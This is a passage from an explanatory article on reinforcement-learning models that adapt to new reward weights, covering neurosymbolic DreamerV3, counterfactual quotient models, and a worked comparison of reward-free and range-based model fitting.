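| Earlier successor-feature method, no model of dynamics | 4 | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Robust version trained on reward changes only | 2 | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Robust version trained on dynamics changes only | 2 | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The version trained only on changes in dynamics had the least accurate values but the second-best policy, another case where more accurate values did not mean better decisions. The top two rows give the fairest comparison because both methods trained in the same environments.

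This experiment tests interpolation in an environment that the method can represent exactly. Slipping is a mixture of two fixed ways of moving, so a weighted sum describes it without error, and nearly all the test settings lie between the training settings. The results therefore don't show how well the method works when its model class can't represent the environment exactly, and the share of optimal actions doesn't measure how much return was lost through the wrong ones.

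### Separating the reward from the rest of the model

Agents that learn from images usually have the reward built into their model. DreamerV3, a widely used system, learns a compressed internal state from which it predicts the next image and the reward, so a new reward requires a new reward predictor. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) modifies DreamerV3 so that it first predicts a few properties named by the user, such as the agent's coordinates, and calculates the reward from those alone. The user can then replace the reward function, and the agent can plan for the new one immediately. The rest of the internal state still holds the other information needed to predict what happens next, such as the direction the agent is facing.

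The researchers trained the models to reach a goal in one of four rooms, in two two-dimensional and two three-dimensional environments, and to push boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. For the test, they moved the goal to the opposite room or, in Sokoban, the targets to the opposite side. The agent had to choose its moves by searching ahead in the learned model, with 256 search steps per move and no further training.

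The agent succeeded in 75.6% of 135 test episodes when every training state was labeled with its correct properties, and in 69.6% when only a few key locations were. The same search in a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most failures came from the limited search, not from errors in the learned model. In the larger three-dimensional environment, the fully supervised agent succeeded in only one of nine episodes at medium distance and none at long distance.

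In a separate test, Tamassia and colleagues let the agents train a new policy inside the learned model. When the properties were fully labelled, the modified agents adapted to all five new tasks. Standard DreamerV3 adapted only to the smallest, even though the researchers had relabelled its stored data with the new rewards.

Moving a goal is a bigger change than shifting reward weights. For dosing, the named properties would be tumour size and drug concentration, and any weighting of the two objectives could be calculated from them. The method fails if a new objective depends on a property that nobody named. It can also fail if the model learned the properties from the training reward alone, because it may have learned a shortcut that works only for that reward. The tests used large neural networks on small worlds, so they are weak evidence of how the method performs when the model has too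 few parameters.

### Predicting only what the actions change

Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, study limited capacity more directly. They start from the fact that a choice depends only on the differences between actions. If a patient's temperature will rise by the same amount with or without a dose, predicting the rise doesn't help to choose the dose. Their model leaves out everything that all actions have in common:

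κ(s, a) = F(s, a) − average over b of F(s, b)

F(s, a) is the discounted sum of features over the next 12 steps if the agent takes action a and then acts at random. As with successor features, the dot product of κ with the weights ranks the actions for any linear reward. To train the model, the researchers copy the simulator's state once for each possible action and run all the copies with the same random events, so shared influences cancel exactly.

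The experiments used four simulated systems: a cart with a pole, a two-jointed arm, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. Each system's state was extended with 64 numbers that drift randomly whatever the agent does, and these were mixed into all the observations. The quotient model, a model of the full next observation and a successor-feature model each had to make predictions through a layer of only eight numbers. The table shows how often each model picked the best first action for 16 linear rewards not used in training.

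| Body (size of real state) | Quotient model | Model predicting the full next observation | Successor features | Value predictor trained on 32 other rewards | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole (5) | 99.98% | 25.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 33% |
| Arm (6) | 95.5% | 26.0% | 34.6% | 85.3% | 20% |
| Cheetah (17) | 64.1% | 26.9% | 37.1% | 61.2% | 20% |
| Walker (24) | 31.3% | 29.9% | 27.2% | 26.7% | 20% |

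The first three models were trained without rewards and had the same architecture and size. The two trained to predict everything did little better than chance, or worse. They had to use very few numbers to represent 64 irrelevant influences along with the relevant ones.

However, limited capacity may not explain the whole gap. Running the copies with shared random events also gave the quotient model much cleaner training targets, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues also made the irrelevant influences large by multiplying them by six before mixing them in. On the walker, even the quotient model predicted the effects of actions less accurately than a model that assumed actions had no effect. The researchers attribute this to the eight-number layer.

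Chen and colleagues caution that the test does not measure long-run task success. It scores only the first action, followed by random behaviour. A real agent would keep pursuing its new goal, so its best first action may be different.

The value predictor is the most relevant comparison for choosing reward weights. Training on 32 varied rewards brought its performance close to the quotient model's on the cart and the cheetah, and far above that of both models of the full future on every body except the walker. Chen and colleagues matched the architectures of only the other three models, so the gap may not be due to the rewards alone. Still, the result suggests that a representative sample of future rewards can help a learner focus on what matters for its decisions.

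### No range or a chosen range

A minimal example shows what each approach risks. Suppose a model has a single number θ, which must stand for two quantities whose true values are 0 and 10. Errors in the first quantity count with weight w and errors in the second with weight 1 − w, so the weighted error is

w · θ² + (1 − w) · (10 − θ)²

A reward-free learner with equal amounts of data on both quantities chooses θ = 5, and its error is 25 for every w. A learner that assumes w is uniformly distributed between 0.75 and 1 chooses θ = 1.25.

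| Weight w | Error without a range (θ = 5) | Error when fitted for 0.75 to 1 (θ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 20.3 |
| 0.69 | 25 | about 25 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 39.1 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 57.8 |

The range-based fit is better than the fit that ignores the weights throughout its range and below it, until w falls to about 0.69. Below that, ignoring the weights is better. Widening the range to 0 to 1 gives θ = 5 again, so preparing for every weight from 0 to 1 gives the same fit as ignoring the weights. If the model had two numbers instead of one, it could fit both quantities exactly, and the choice between the approaches wouldn't matter.

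Real returns are less orderly because they change only when the plan does. Maximum likelihood, the reward-free method in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues, nearly matched RDF in 2D-World but failed in the dosing test. So a reward-free fit may be nearly as good as a range-based one, or useless, depending on whether its errors affect the plan.

The two approaches can also be combined, because only fitting the model requires a range of weights. A hospital could explore without reward weights, fit a small model for the range it expects, and keep the recorded transitions. If its priorities later moved outside that range, it could refit the model and estimate the returns from those transitions, as Joseph and colleagues did. It could not do this if it had kept only the fitted model.
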